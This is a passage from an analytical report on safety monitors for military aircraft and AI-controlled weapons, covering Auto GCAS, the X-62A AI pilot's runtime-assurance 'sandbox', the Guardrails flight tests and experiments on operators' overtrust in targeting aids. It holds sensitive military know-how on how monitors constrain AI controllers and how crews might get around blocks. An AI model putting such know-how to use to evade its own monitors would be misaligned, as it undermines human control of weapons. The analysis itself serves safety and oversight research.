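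The usual reply to Sagan and Perrow is that their arguments are strongest against layers that resemble each other, depend on the same information or interact in complicated ways. The two locks in an artillery fuze respond to different physical effects, and adding one isn't expected to make the other less reliable. A weapon's monitor can follow the same principle by using measured limits, such as the distance from mapped houses, and by getting friendly troops' positions over a separate network.

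People and image recognisers also make different mistakes, which is useful when combining them. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention tests in which recognisers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily notice. A person's advantage depends on seeing the original picture before the AI's label appears on it. Showing the unmarked image first would take a second or two and make the person's check more independent of the AI's.

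Diversity is the main protection against common-cause failures in nuclear plants' digital controls, but it also makes the systems more complex and can introduce new errors. Nor does it protect against a faulty requirement, since two teams that write separate programs from that requirement will both reproduce the fault. The best additions are therefore simple as well as different, so a clock or a height limit is a better choice than a second neural network.

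Designers also tend to overestimate how independent their layers are. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's defence science laboratory, counter this by attaching "defeaters", or specific reasons for doubt, to each claim in a safety case. The engineers must answer each defeater with evidence or change the design. For the claim that the operator and the monitor fail independently, an obvious defeater is that both use the drone's reported position. The engineers could test this by shifting the reported position by two kilometres in a live exercise and counting how many layers still stop the attack.

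## Flight tests and service records of automated safety monitors

Most published live tests of military safety monitors involve systems meant to keep aircraft from hitting the ground, hitting each other or leaving their permitted airspace. The best documented of these monitors is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance, although it supervises a human pilot rather than an AI.

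### How Auto GCAS predicts a crash

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on something else. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Older systems only gave a warning, which does nothing for an unconscious pilot. Auto GCAS flies the aircraft out of danger by itself. A 2009 NASA briefing by Skoog, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

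1. The software reads the aircraft's position and movement from instruments already on board.
2. It looks up the terrain ahead in a stored digital map and keeps only the highest point at each distance.
3. It simulates a recovery from the current position: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and a climb. The simulation takes account of the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
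4. It compares the simulated path with the terrain, allowing for errors in both.
5. If waiting any longer would make the recovery too late, the autopilot flies it and then gives control back to the pilot.

This is the Simplex method, with the pilot as the primary controller and the pull-up as the fallback. Separate integrity checks look for faulty data.

### Choosing the moment to take over

According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the designers of Auto GCAS wanted it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order makes sense even though preventing collisions is the system's purpose, because pilots can switch it off and probably would if it kept interrupting low-level flying.

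To find out how late the system had to act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers compared when the pilots pulled up with the last moment at which the strongest possible pull-up would clear the ground, and called the time between the two the "nuisance budget". If a pilot is comfortable until 1.5 seconds before that last moment, an automatic recovery will feel like a nuisance only if it starts before then.

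Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. Height is a poor measure because an aircraft at 600 metres has six seconds before impact if it is descending at 100 metres per second, but only two at 300 metres per second.

Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalizes this by requiring at least one control input to reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the obstacle. If a gentle turn is enough to avoid the obstacle, the system has acted too early. Pilots can therefore be most annoyed by the smooth filters that engineers often prefer.

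The flight tests gradually reduced the time the crew would have to react if the system failed. Under Skoog's plan, engineers simulated every run beforehand, and the first flights left the crew at least four seconds. Later runs left three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, unless the crew reached its comfort limit first. The plan covered inverted flight and dives as steep as 90 degrees. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. A participant saw no nuisance activations on the final flight, although the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor.

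Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly for its lack of false alarms. The pilots also liked the pair of arrows on the cockpit display that come together as a recovery approaches, and that the recovery manoeuvre matched their training. Because these were test pilots with long experience of the system, ordinary squadron pilots might have been harder to convince.

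### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

According to Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, the US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures and reports that all 12 aircraft were F-16s. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved "at least 13" pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

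Counting each of these events as a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The evidence for this can be strong. In one case described by the U.S. Air Force, an instructor saw a student's jet pull out of a rapid descent but could not tell whether the student or the system had done it. The recording of the cockpit display later showed that the student had lost consciousness and that Auto GCAS had engaged. In another case, shown in a video that Lockheed Martin published, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. The system very likely saved the student, but the student contributed to the recovery.

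Pilots who lose consciousness do not always crash. Popular Science mentions a pilot who blacked out over Oregon in 2019 and damaged the aircraft but did not crash. Investigators therefore have to judge whether each pilot would have recovered in time.

The count also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent and the hours that pilots flew with it switched off. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* presents this goal as something the system can do, stating that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. The 12 saves cannot confirm that figure. Even if Auto GCAS had never missed a crash, 12 successes out of 12 would show with 95% confidence only that it prevents more than about 78% of them.

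Still, this evidence is better than any available for a monitor on a weapon. Israel plans to fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s, and the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler jamming aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

It is unclear whether pilots take more risks because of the system. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use the display arrows to fly closer to the ground. A test commander quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory told pilots not to use the system "as a crutch" and to fly as if it were not there. Neither source includes measurements of how pilots fly with the system, which would show whether the overcompensation Sagan warned about is a problem here.

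### An AI pilot with a human fallback

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that AI can fly. Its safety arrangement reverses that of Auto GCAS, with the AI as the primary controller and a human as the fallback. A safety pilot stays on board to take over in an emergency, as Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence progresses from simulation dogfighting F-16s to real flight* explains. Castrejon describes a monitor that restricts the AI to a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than the aircraft can manage. If the AI leaves this "sandbox", control switches to the human.

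The AI then flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres before it attacked, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

Shield AI, an American company that supplied some of the AI, gives two of the limits in its account, *Autonomy for the World*. Crews had to break off if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The company describes "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority but doesn't say how many occurred. The closest approach was 2,000 feet, twice the minimum distance. Two fighters flying nose to nose could plausibly close at 500 metres per second, which would leave a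 human about 0.6 seconds to react before they reached the 1,000-foot limit.

The monitor made testing faster, as the theory of runtime assurance predicts. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an AI agent, update it and fly it again within hours without safety or airworthiness issues.

In early flights, experienced pilots noticed that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a problem the fixed limits had not revealed. They suggested a rule tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to its training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

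In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Humans had locked on to the target in the 2024 dogfights, but in these tests the AI did so itself, using an infrared sensor. The figure counts only completed intercepts, so it does not measure how often the AI failed. Because the target was a known T-38, the AI also did not have to tell a fighter from an airliner.

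A parallel set of tests, HAVE HOLIDAYS, included "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users, according to a caption from the U.S. Air Force (2026). The caption gives no results.

### Guardrails on a fighter

Kerianne Hobbs, an Air Force researcher who works on runtime assurance, told Castrejon that she hoped to add geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside an area on the map, and that combining several kinds of limit was one of the biggest challenges. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that a monitor called Guardrails used geofencing and combined several kinds of limit on the X-62A in September 2024. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

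Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is roughly the smallest margin to any limit that the aircraft would have left if it began the backup manoeuvre now. The constant β sets how quickly control passes from the pilot to the backup as this margin shrinks. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises to 1 as h falls to zero, where the backup has full control.

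In an invented example near a minimum height, the pilot pushes the nose down, commanding 0.5 g, while the backup commands 1.5 g to pull up. β is 0.01 per foot.

| Margin h | Backup's share of control, λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 5% | 0.55 g |
| 100 feet | 37% | 0.87 g |
| 30 feet | 74% | 1.24 g |
| 0 feet | 100% | 1.5 g |

Steady level flight takes 1 g, so the aircraft stops curving downwards and starts to level out somewhere between 100 and 30 feet, even though the pilot is still pushing. The blend needs less computing power than a filter that searches for the closest safe command.

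The team flew 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot could not push the aircraft below 18,700 feet or above 22,700 feet. In another, the pilot flew straight at the geofence. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it and kept it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. The longest test combined a geofence, a minimum height and limits on g-force, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

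Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. The aircraft stayed within the height limits and the geofence, but it briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the model simplified how the aircraft's controls responded. The aircraft also bounced mildly up and down near the height limits as the balance between pilot and backup kept changing. Guardrails began to act relatively far from the minimum height, which might well have exhausted a pilot's tolerance for unnecessary interventions on a real low-level mission.

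Fourteen successes are encouraging but do not establish a low failure rate. Even if the test points had been a random sample of dangerous situations, the results would show with 95% confidence only that Guardrails succeeds more than about 81% of the time. The team instead chose the points in advance, in order of increasing difficulty, which is sensible for a first trial. The mathematical model also ignored wind. The design can supervise an AI, but in these flights it supervised only a person.

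### Uncrewed aircraft without a safety pilot

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. They have no one on board to take over from the AI. Their shared autonomy architecture, A-GRA, lets the Air Force install one company's mission software on another company's aircraft. By February 2026, the General Atomics YFQ-42 had flown with software from RTX Collins, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*. Anduril's YFQ-44 had Shield AI's software installed but had not yet flown with it.

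These flights showed that the software could be interchangeable. Defense One reports no results for safety monitors, but a common architecture could make them easier to evaluate, because testers could run the same monitor with several AIs and compare how often it intervenes.

A YFQ-42 crashed in April 2026. The president of General Atomics' aircraft division traced the crash to a fault in a newly designed autopilot, Aviation Week reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Such a fault can defeat a monitor that checks only the mission AI, because the monitor may correctly order a climb that a broken autopilot cannot carry out.

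Shield AI is developing a monitor of this kind, which sits between its mission AI, Hivemind, and the flight controls. The company's partner in the project is a firm led by Skoog, the engineer behind the NASA briefing on Auto GCAS. Logan (2025), a Shield AI engineering director, describes three tests in *Resilient Shield*, a company blog post:

| Date | Aircraft | Situation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
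| June 2025 | Cessna 170 light aircraft | Simulated terrain ahead | The monitor gave "Pull Up" warnings |
| August 2025 | Remote-controlled Believer | Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain | The monitor stepped in and prevented the simulated impact |
| November 2025 | Bearhawk 5 light aircraft | Four kinds of conflict with other traffic, and one with traffic on one side and terrain ahead | In the combined case, the aircraft turned left and climbed clear |

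The August test is especially relevant because the monitor overruled an AI instead of a person. Logan does not say how many runs the company made or how often the monitor stepped in needlessly. In the November flights, the system detected other aircraft by the positions they broadcast, so it would have missed any aircraft that broadcast nothing. The company plans to deal with such aircraft next.

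Japan and the United States have also agreed to jointly research runtime assurance for uncrewed combat aircraft. FlightGlobal describes the project's aims but gives no test results.

### Stopping a weapon

The published test that comes closest to a monitor stopping a weapon involved a US Navy system for missile trials. A test missile that strays off course could kill people outside the range, so traditionally a person on the ground watches its path and can end the flight by radio. The new Navy system makes this decision on board by comparing the missile's position from satellite navigation with boundaries that planners loaded before launch.

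On 13 September 2025 the Navy tested the unit on a crewed NASA aircraft that stood in for the missile. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) reports that the unit issued termination commands when the aircraft crossed the boundary and when the testers simulated a loss of satellite signal. It also correctly disabled itself once the aircraft had passed a preset gate. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods, which makes it easier to repeat.

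This monitor enforces the same kind of limit as the brigade drone's permitted area, and it stops the weapon by default when it loses position data. But the simulated fault was a missing signal, which is easier to detect than a false position from an enemy transmitter.

The accounts of these programmes do not include a test in which a monitor blocked an AI's request to release a weapon. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The U.S. Air Force (2026) announced a live-fire test for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft in July 2026, which would have been a good opportunity to test a monitor in this way.

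### From flight limits to targets

The flight record supports using monitors to enforce limits on area, height and distance from objects whose position is known. Similar software can probably keep a weapon inside a permitted area if its position data is correct. A time limit should be easier to enforce because it needs only a reliable clock.

Auto GCAS can compare the aircraft's path with a map of terrain that hardly changes from year to year, but a monitor that must recognise a wrong target has no such map to show which lorries on a road are military.

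Auto GCAS can also avoid false alarms by waiting, and still act in time. Nearly every pilot who dives towards the ground intends to pull up, and the few who are in trouble become obvious in the last second or two because they have not done so. Waiting does not help a monitor distinguish mistaken attacks from correct ones, because a drone diving at a farmer's lorry behaves exactly like one diving at a rocket launcher until impact.

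Another difference is how much reason people have to override the monitor. No conscious pilot wants to hit the ground, so pilots have little reason to fight a well-timed recovery. An operator who is convinced that a lorry is hostile may have good reason to override a block, particularly if a real launcher has already escaped because of an earlier one.

The test methods apply to weapon monitors better than the results do. Engineers obtained 1,600 recoveries by deliberately aiming an aircraft at the ground. Testers could similarly send a drone with an inert weapon against mock launchers, cranes, ambulances and actors with white flags, and count both missed violations and false blocks. If the monitor stopped 300 out of 300 attacks that it should have stopped, testers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% in similar scenes. Before a brigade relies on the monitor in combat, testers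 could also apply the idea behind the nuisance budget by asking operators which blocks they would have accepted.

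## Experiments with people who supervise targeting aids

In the invented example with 1,000 proposed attacks, most of the monitor's benefit disappeared once the operator came to trust it. Researchers have measured such trust by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. In the experiments described here, the aid only advises and the person controls the trigger, so the aid is closer to a warning device than to a monitor that can block a shot. The operator still has to decide how carefully to examine a target that a machine has already checked.

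### Identification aids for soldiers

In the earliest of these experiments, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of army terrain and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier (*Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*). Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that also looked for the soldier and was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

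The students relied on the aid when it was wrong (misuse) with a probability of 0.27, and rejected it when it was right (disuse) with a probability of 0.13. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, even when the aid was wrong two times in five. The misuse figure probably overstates how much the students deferred to the aid, because when both missed a well-hidden soldier, the student may not have seen him. The students also faced no danger and could not hurt anyone.

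The team asked for a more realistic test, and the US Army Research Laboratory ran one with live ammunition in late 2002. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) had 12 military police officers fire rifles at pop-up targets between 75 and 200 metres away. In each round, ten targets had an enemy camouflage pattern and five had the American one. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless the shooter hit it.

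The aid imitated an IFF system for infantry, in which a device on the rifle queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. The shooter pressed a switch and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The perfect version recognised all five friends, while the 60% version recognised three and returned "unknown" for the other two. Kogler told the shooters which version they had. The shooters wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

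Without the aid, shooters in the darkest goggles fired at an average of 3.4 of the five friends. With the perfect aid, nobody fired at a friend in 180 chances. The 60% aid clearly helped only in the darkest goggles, and even there it was worse than the perfect one. In the clearest goggles, its results did not differ significantly from the perfect aid's, presumably because shooters could see most of the friends it missed.

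The aid did not slow the shooters down. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but the shooters fired at enemies after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten, and the aid made no significant difference to that rate.

This is encouraging for automated checks, but neither version of the aid ever labelled an enemy as a friend, so the test left out an important kind of error, the equivalent of a false block. Twelve shooters are also too few to rule out moderate differences. Kogler warns that an unreliable aid could increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it, although shooters never did significantly worse with the 60% version than with no aid.

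An earlier army estimate put the reliability of the real hardware at nearly 99%, but flat batteries, broken antennas and allied troops without transponders could all lower it in the field. These problems make an aid that is only 60% reliable more plausible.

### Knowing how reliable the aid is

After each round, Kogler asked the shooters how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. They relied more on the aid as the goggles got darker. Their answers did not differ significantly between the 60% and perfect versions, although the shooters knew which one they had. Knowing an aid's reliability may therefore affect reliance less than one would hope, at least for people who can barely see the target.

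Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the value of this information directly at the University of Toronto. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their work for Canada's defence research agency. They judged each participant by the share of enemies shot, H, and the share of friends shot, F. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions under uncertainty, combines these shares into a measure of sensitivity:

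sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who shoots 90% of enemies and 10% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2.6. Someone who shoots 95% of enemies and 18% of friends has about the same sensitivity but is more willing to fire. This willingness is called response bias and is measured separately from sensitivity.

Researchers can calculate the best response bias for a given aid and compare it with what people actually do. Suppose 100 friends and 100 enemies pass a checkpoint, and the aid recognises 60% of the friends. The "unknown" group then contains 40 friends and 100 enemies. If shooting a friend is k times as bad as letting an enemy go, the soldier should fire at an "unknown" figure only when

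P(view | enemy) / P(view | friend) > k × 40/100

The left side is the probability of the soldier's view of the figure if it were an enemy, divided by the probability of that view if it were a friend. For k = 10, this ratio must be more than four. An aid that recognises 90% of friends leaves ten of them in the "unknown" group, so the threshold drops to one. A soldier who uses the lower threshold with the weaker aid is relying on that aid too much.

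Participants struggled to estimate how reliable their aid was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. When the researchers told them the true reliability, both trust and reliance became more appropriate.

This result is more favourable than that of Kogler's survey, and it rests on what participants did rather than what they said. However, appropriate reliance does not necessarily mean fewer friends shot. In the checkpoint example, a soldier who learns that the aid is better than he thought should fire more readily, which would put some of the remaining friends at greater risk.

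### Giving up a correct answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would abandon their own judgment for worthless advice. The first experiment had 135 participants at a university, and the second had 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemy sites and four as civilian ones. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian site.

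After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion. It agreed with half of the answers and disagreed with the rest, whether or not they were correct. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike before it began.

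| | University experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance mattered little. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than a projected one, and a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid.

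It can be reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems more capable. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who changed their answers had been only about 50% confident in their original ones. They wrongly believed that the robot was good at the task, and they could not learn otherwise because nobody told them which answers were right. Drone operators who never find out what they hit may have the same problem.

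Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". If operators behave the same way, bad advice would cause more abandoned attacks on real enemies than mistaken attacks on civilians.

The main weakness is the task, because remembering a symbol that flashed past is very different from studying a lorry on a video feed. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The experiments show how readily uncertain people defer, but the percentages should not be applied to drone crews.

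*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to combat identification and a much larger sample: about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

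Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiments. About half the advice would have disagreed with participants. If they hardly ever changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in a little under half of the disagreements.

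In the study's best-known finding, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People may therefore become more trusting of AI when they learn a little about it and more careful once they know a lot.

The evidence for the top of this curve is weak, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since half the advice was right. Among participants who had done worst during practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice. Their accuracy when the AI corrected a wrong answer rose with background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing background and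 did not train anyone, so a course on AI might not have the same effect.

People can be more sceptical when the advice is about ethics. In the 2025 field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants considered military dilemmas with a robot or a human adviser. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody in the robot group described following it blindly. But participants were reporting their own reasons and may have underestimated the robot's influence. An operator could also distrust a machine's moral advice and still believe it when it labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher.

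### Time pressure and long watches

Time pressure may be one reason people follow bad advice. In the aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds could have both less time and a more obscured picture, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

The robot experiments suggest a different cause, missing information. Participants could look at the last photograph for as long as they liked, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. More time did not help because the photograph no longer contained the mark they needed to remember. Similarly, the proposed five-second minimum for a human decision would do little for an operator whose image is too blurred to distinguish a crane from a launcher, unless the operator could use the time to get more information, for example by zooming in or asking another unit.

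People on long watches also start to miss rare signals. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

People are more likely to miss targets that appear rarely, even when they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

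A good monitor makes the operator's task more like the second of these searches. In the invented example, the better monitor cuts the share of wrong proposals from one in 50 to about one in 117. An operator who sees ten proposals a day would see a wrong one roughly every 12 days instead of every five. The aids in the experiments with students, shooters and robots were wrong far more often than this, so the participants had much more reason to stay alert.

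People are worse at noticing automation failures when they are working on several things at once. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers supervise an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers with no other tasks noticed nearly all of the failures. An operator may therefore be a much better check when supervising one drone than when supervising six.

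These vigilance findings are decades old, but they are probably less outdated than findings about trust in a particular technology because they concern human attention. Airports partly address lapses in attention by inserting artificial images of weapons into real X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Armed forces could similarly insert false targets among the proposed targets in a simulator, but doing so in live missions would be much riskier.

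### Which remedies improved accuracy

The clearest improvement came from a display in the Toronto project. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson showed participants the aid's reliability in different ways, including a graphic that faded as reliability fell. According to Bryant, this raised sensitivity, meaning that participants became better at telling friends from enemies, not just more cautious. Combining the identification and its reliability in one display also led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately, perhaps because a hurried soldier may look at the answer and skip the number beside it.

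*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested transparency, which means telling people more about how the aid works, and feedback intended to help them adjust their trust. Greater transparency had benefits, but the feedback did not improve how accurately people used the aid. Adding feedback to a more transparent aid brought no further gain.

| Remedy | Measured result | Evidence that decisions became more accurate |
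|---|---|---|
| Graphic that fades as reliability falls | Higher sensitivity | Yes |
| Identification and reliability in one display | More appropriate reliance | Indirect |
| Telling people the aid's true reliability | More appropriate trust and reliance | Indirect |
| Different ways of activating the aid or giving its answer | Trust changed, but reliance generally did not | No |
| Greater transparency | Better use of the aid | Yes |
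| Feedback intended to adjust trust | No benefit | No |

In both the robot and aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and many still abandoned it. Asking for a human judgment before showing the AI's label, a popular remedy, therefore did not give full protection. It may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment tested this with a group that saw the advice first.

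One advantage of this order is that software can record the operator's first answer. If an operator calls a vehicle a crane but then approves an attack after the AI labels it a launcher, the system could hold the attack until a second person has looked. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two other measures: requiring a period of thought before any advice appears, and showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals rather than supervising weapons.

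The value of giving reasons for a block is harder to judge from these results. The benefits of transparency suggest that a message such as "last camera fix nine seconds old" would help an operator more than a red light would. A reason based on a measured limit is also easy to check. If the reason is "vehicle resembles an ambulance", the operator would still have to examine the image, because the message only repeats the recogniser's classification.

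Some designs make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though it agreed at random. In the aircraft experiment, people were more likely to change their answers if the researchers described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training", although the advice was no better. An armed force that compares displays by asking operators how confident they feel could therefore choose the wrong one.

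### Volunteers at screens and trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft with such an aid, and that there is no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently. This is hard to accept, because an air defence crew that scored as these participants did in practice would not be on duty. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, even though they had no time limit and a clear picture.

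Participants in the experiment who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Trained crews might therefore resist bad advice better than the average volunteer. But a crew that has used an aid for months without seeing it fail has had more opportunity to become complacent than anyone in a half-hour experiment.

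Soldiers show these effects too. Kogler's military police relied more on the aid when they could not see well, much as Holbrook's volunteers deferred when they were unsure, though seven of the 12 police had only one year of experience. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village without an aid. After a briefing that warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile figures and mistook slightly more friendly or neutral ones for enemies. A label reading "launcher" might similarly influence an operator who has not yet looked closely.

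Direct comparisons between soldiers and students are hard to interpret. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students (average age 19) with 29 special operations members (average age 38) when human and automated advice conflicted. Any difference between the groups could come from military training, age or the kind of person who joins special forces.

Another limitation is that the experiments by Kogler, Holbrook and colleagues, and Horowitz and Kahn used aids with scripted answers, with errors that the researchers had planned or left to chance. A real recogniser makes more mistakes on some kinds of image than on others. Some of these mistakes would be easy for a person to notice, but others would occur on the same images that people find hard, such as a lorry half hidden by trees. Random errors leave out these shared mistakes, which are the common-cause failures that matter most when an operator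 and an AI share a camera.

The experiments that used rifles and military scenes are also between 17 and 25 years old. Their findings about poor vision and misleading displays probably still hold, but those about trust may not, because people who use AI every day could have become more wary of it or more dependent on it.

### Operator alone, aid alone and both together

To find out whether two layers are better than one, an experiment should measure the operator alone, the machine alone and the two together. None of the experiments with rifles, slides or robots was designed to make this full comparison, but some of their results allow a rough one.

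In the robot experiments, participants' first answers, given without the robot's help, were correct 72% of the time in the university experiment and 65% online. The robot alone would have been right half the time, because its advice was random. When it agreed with participants, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy changed very little. Averaging those trials with the ones in which it disagreed gives about 63% correct after the robot's advice in the university experiment and 53% online, so participants did better alone in both.

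A person supervising a reliable aid can make more errors than the aid would alone. Suppose the average rates of misuse and disuse that Dzindolet and colleagues found applied at each level of reliability. A student with an aid that was right 90% of the time would then be wrong in 13% of the cases where the aid was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. The student's overall error rate would be 14.4%, compared with 10% for the aid alone.

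| Reliability of the aid | Aid alone is wrong | Student with the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 75% | 25% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 18.6% |

On these assumptions, students made fewer mistakes than the weaker aids would have made alone, but more than the best aid would have. This doesn't mean that a weapon with a 90% recogniser should work alone, because the students only had to judge whether a slide showed a soldier, and a false alarm counted the same as a miss. In an attack, a person who prevents a few strikes on civilians may be worth having even if total errors rise.

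Kogler's test is the most favourable to layering. Without any aid, a machine that fired at every "unknown" target would have hit all five friends. It would have hit two with the 60% aid and none with the perfect one. Shooters in clear goggles did almost as well with the 60% aid as with the perfect one, so they did better than the 60% aid would have done alone. Shooters in the darkest goggles could add little because they had almost no information of their own. An operator is most useful as a second layer when he can see something that the machine has missed.

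To test a real safety monitor, researchers would also need to let it block shots, sometimes wrongly, and record whether the crew looked less carefully or tried to get around it. They could do this in a simulator. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the operator's catch rate from 50% to 30%, they would need about 93 wrong proposals with the monitor and 93 without it, if the decisions were independent. The crews should see hundreds of correct proposals between the wrong ones, since otherwise they would be more alert than on a real watch.

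## Official investigations of mistaken attacks under layered controls

Accident investigations cover whole systems, with real crews, orders, radios and radars, while experiments can isolate one weakness at a time. Four American cases have detailed public findings. In 1994 the layers of control were almost all procedures, in 2003 a computer classified the targets, and in 1988 and 2024 a ship's crew made the decision with the help of automated displays. None of these weapons had a separate safety monitor that could block a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft. The cases are therefore evidence of how the established checks fail and what information a monitor would have needed.

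### USS Vincennes, 1988

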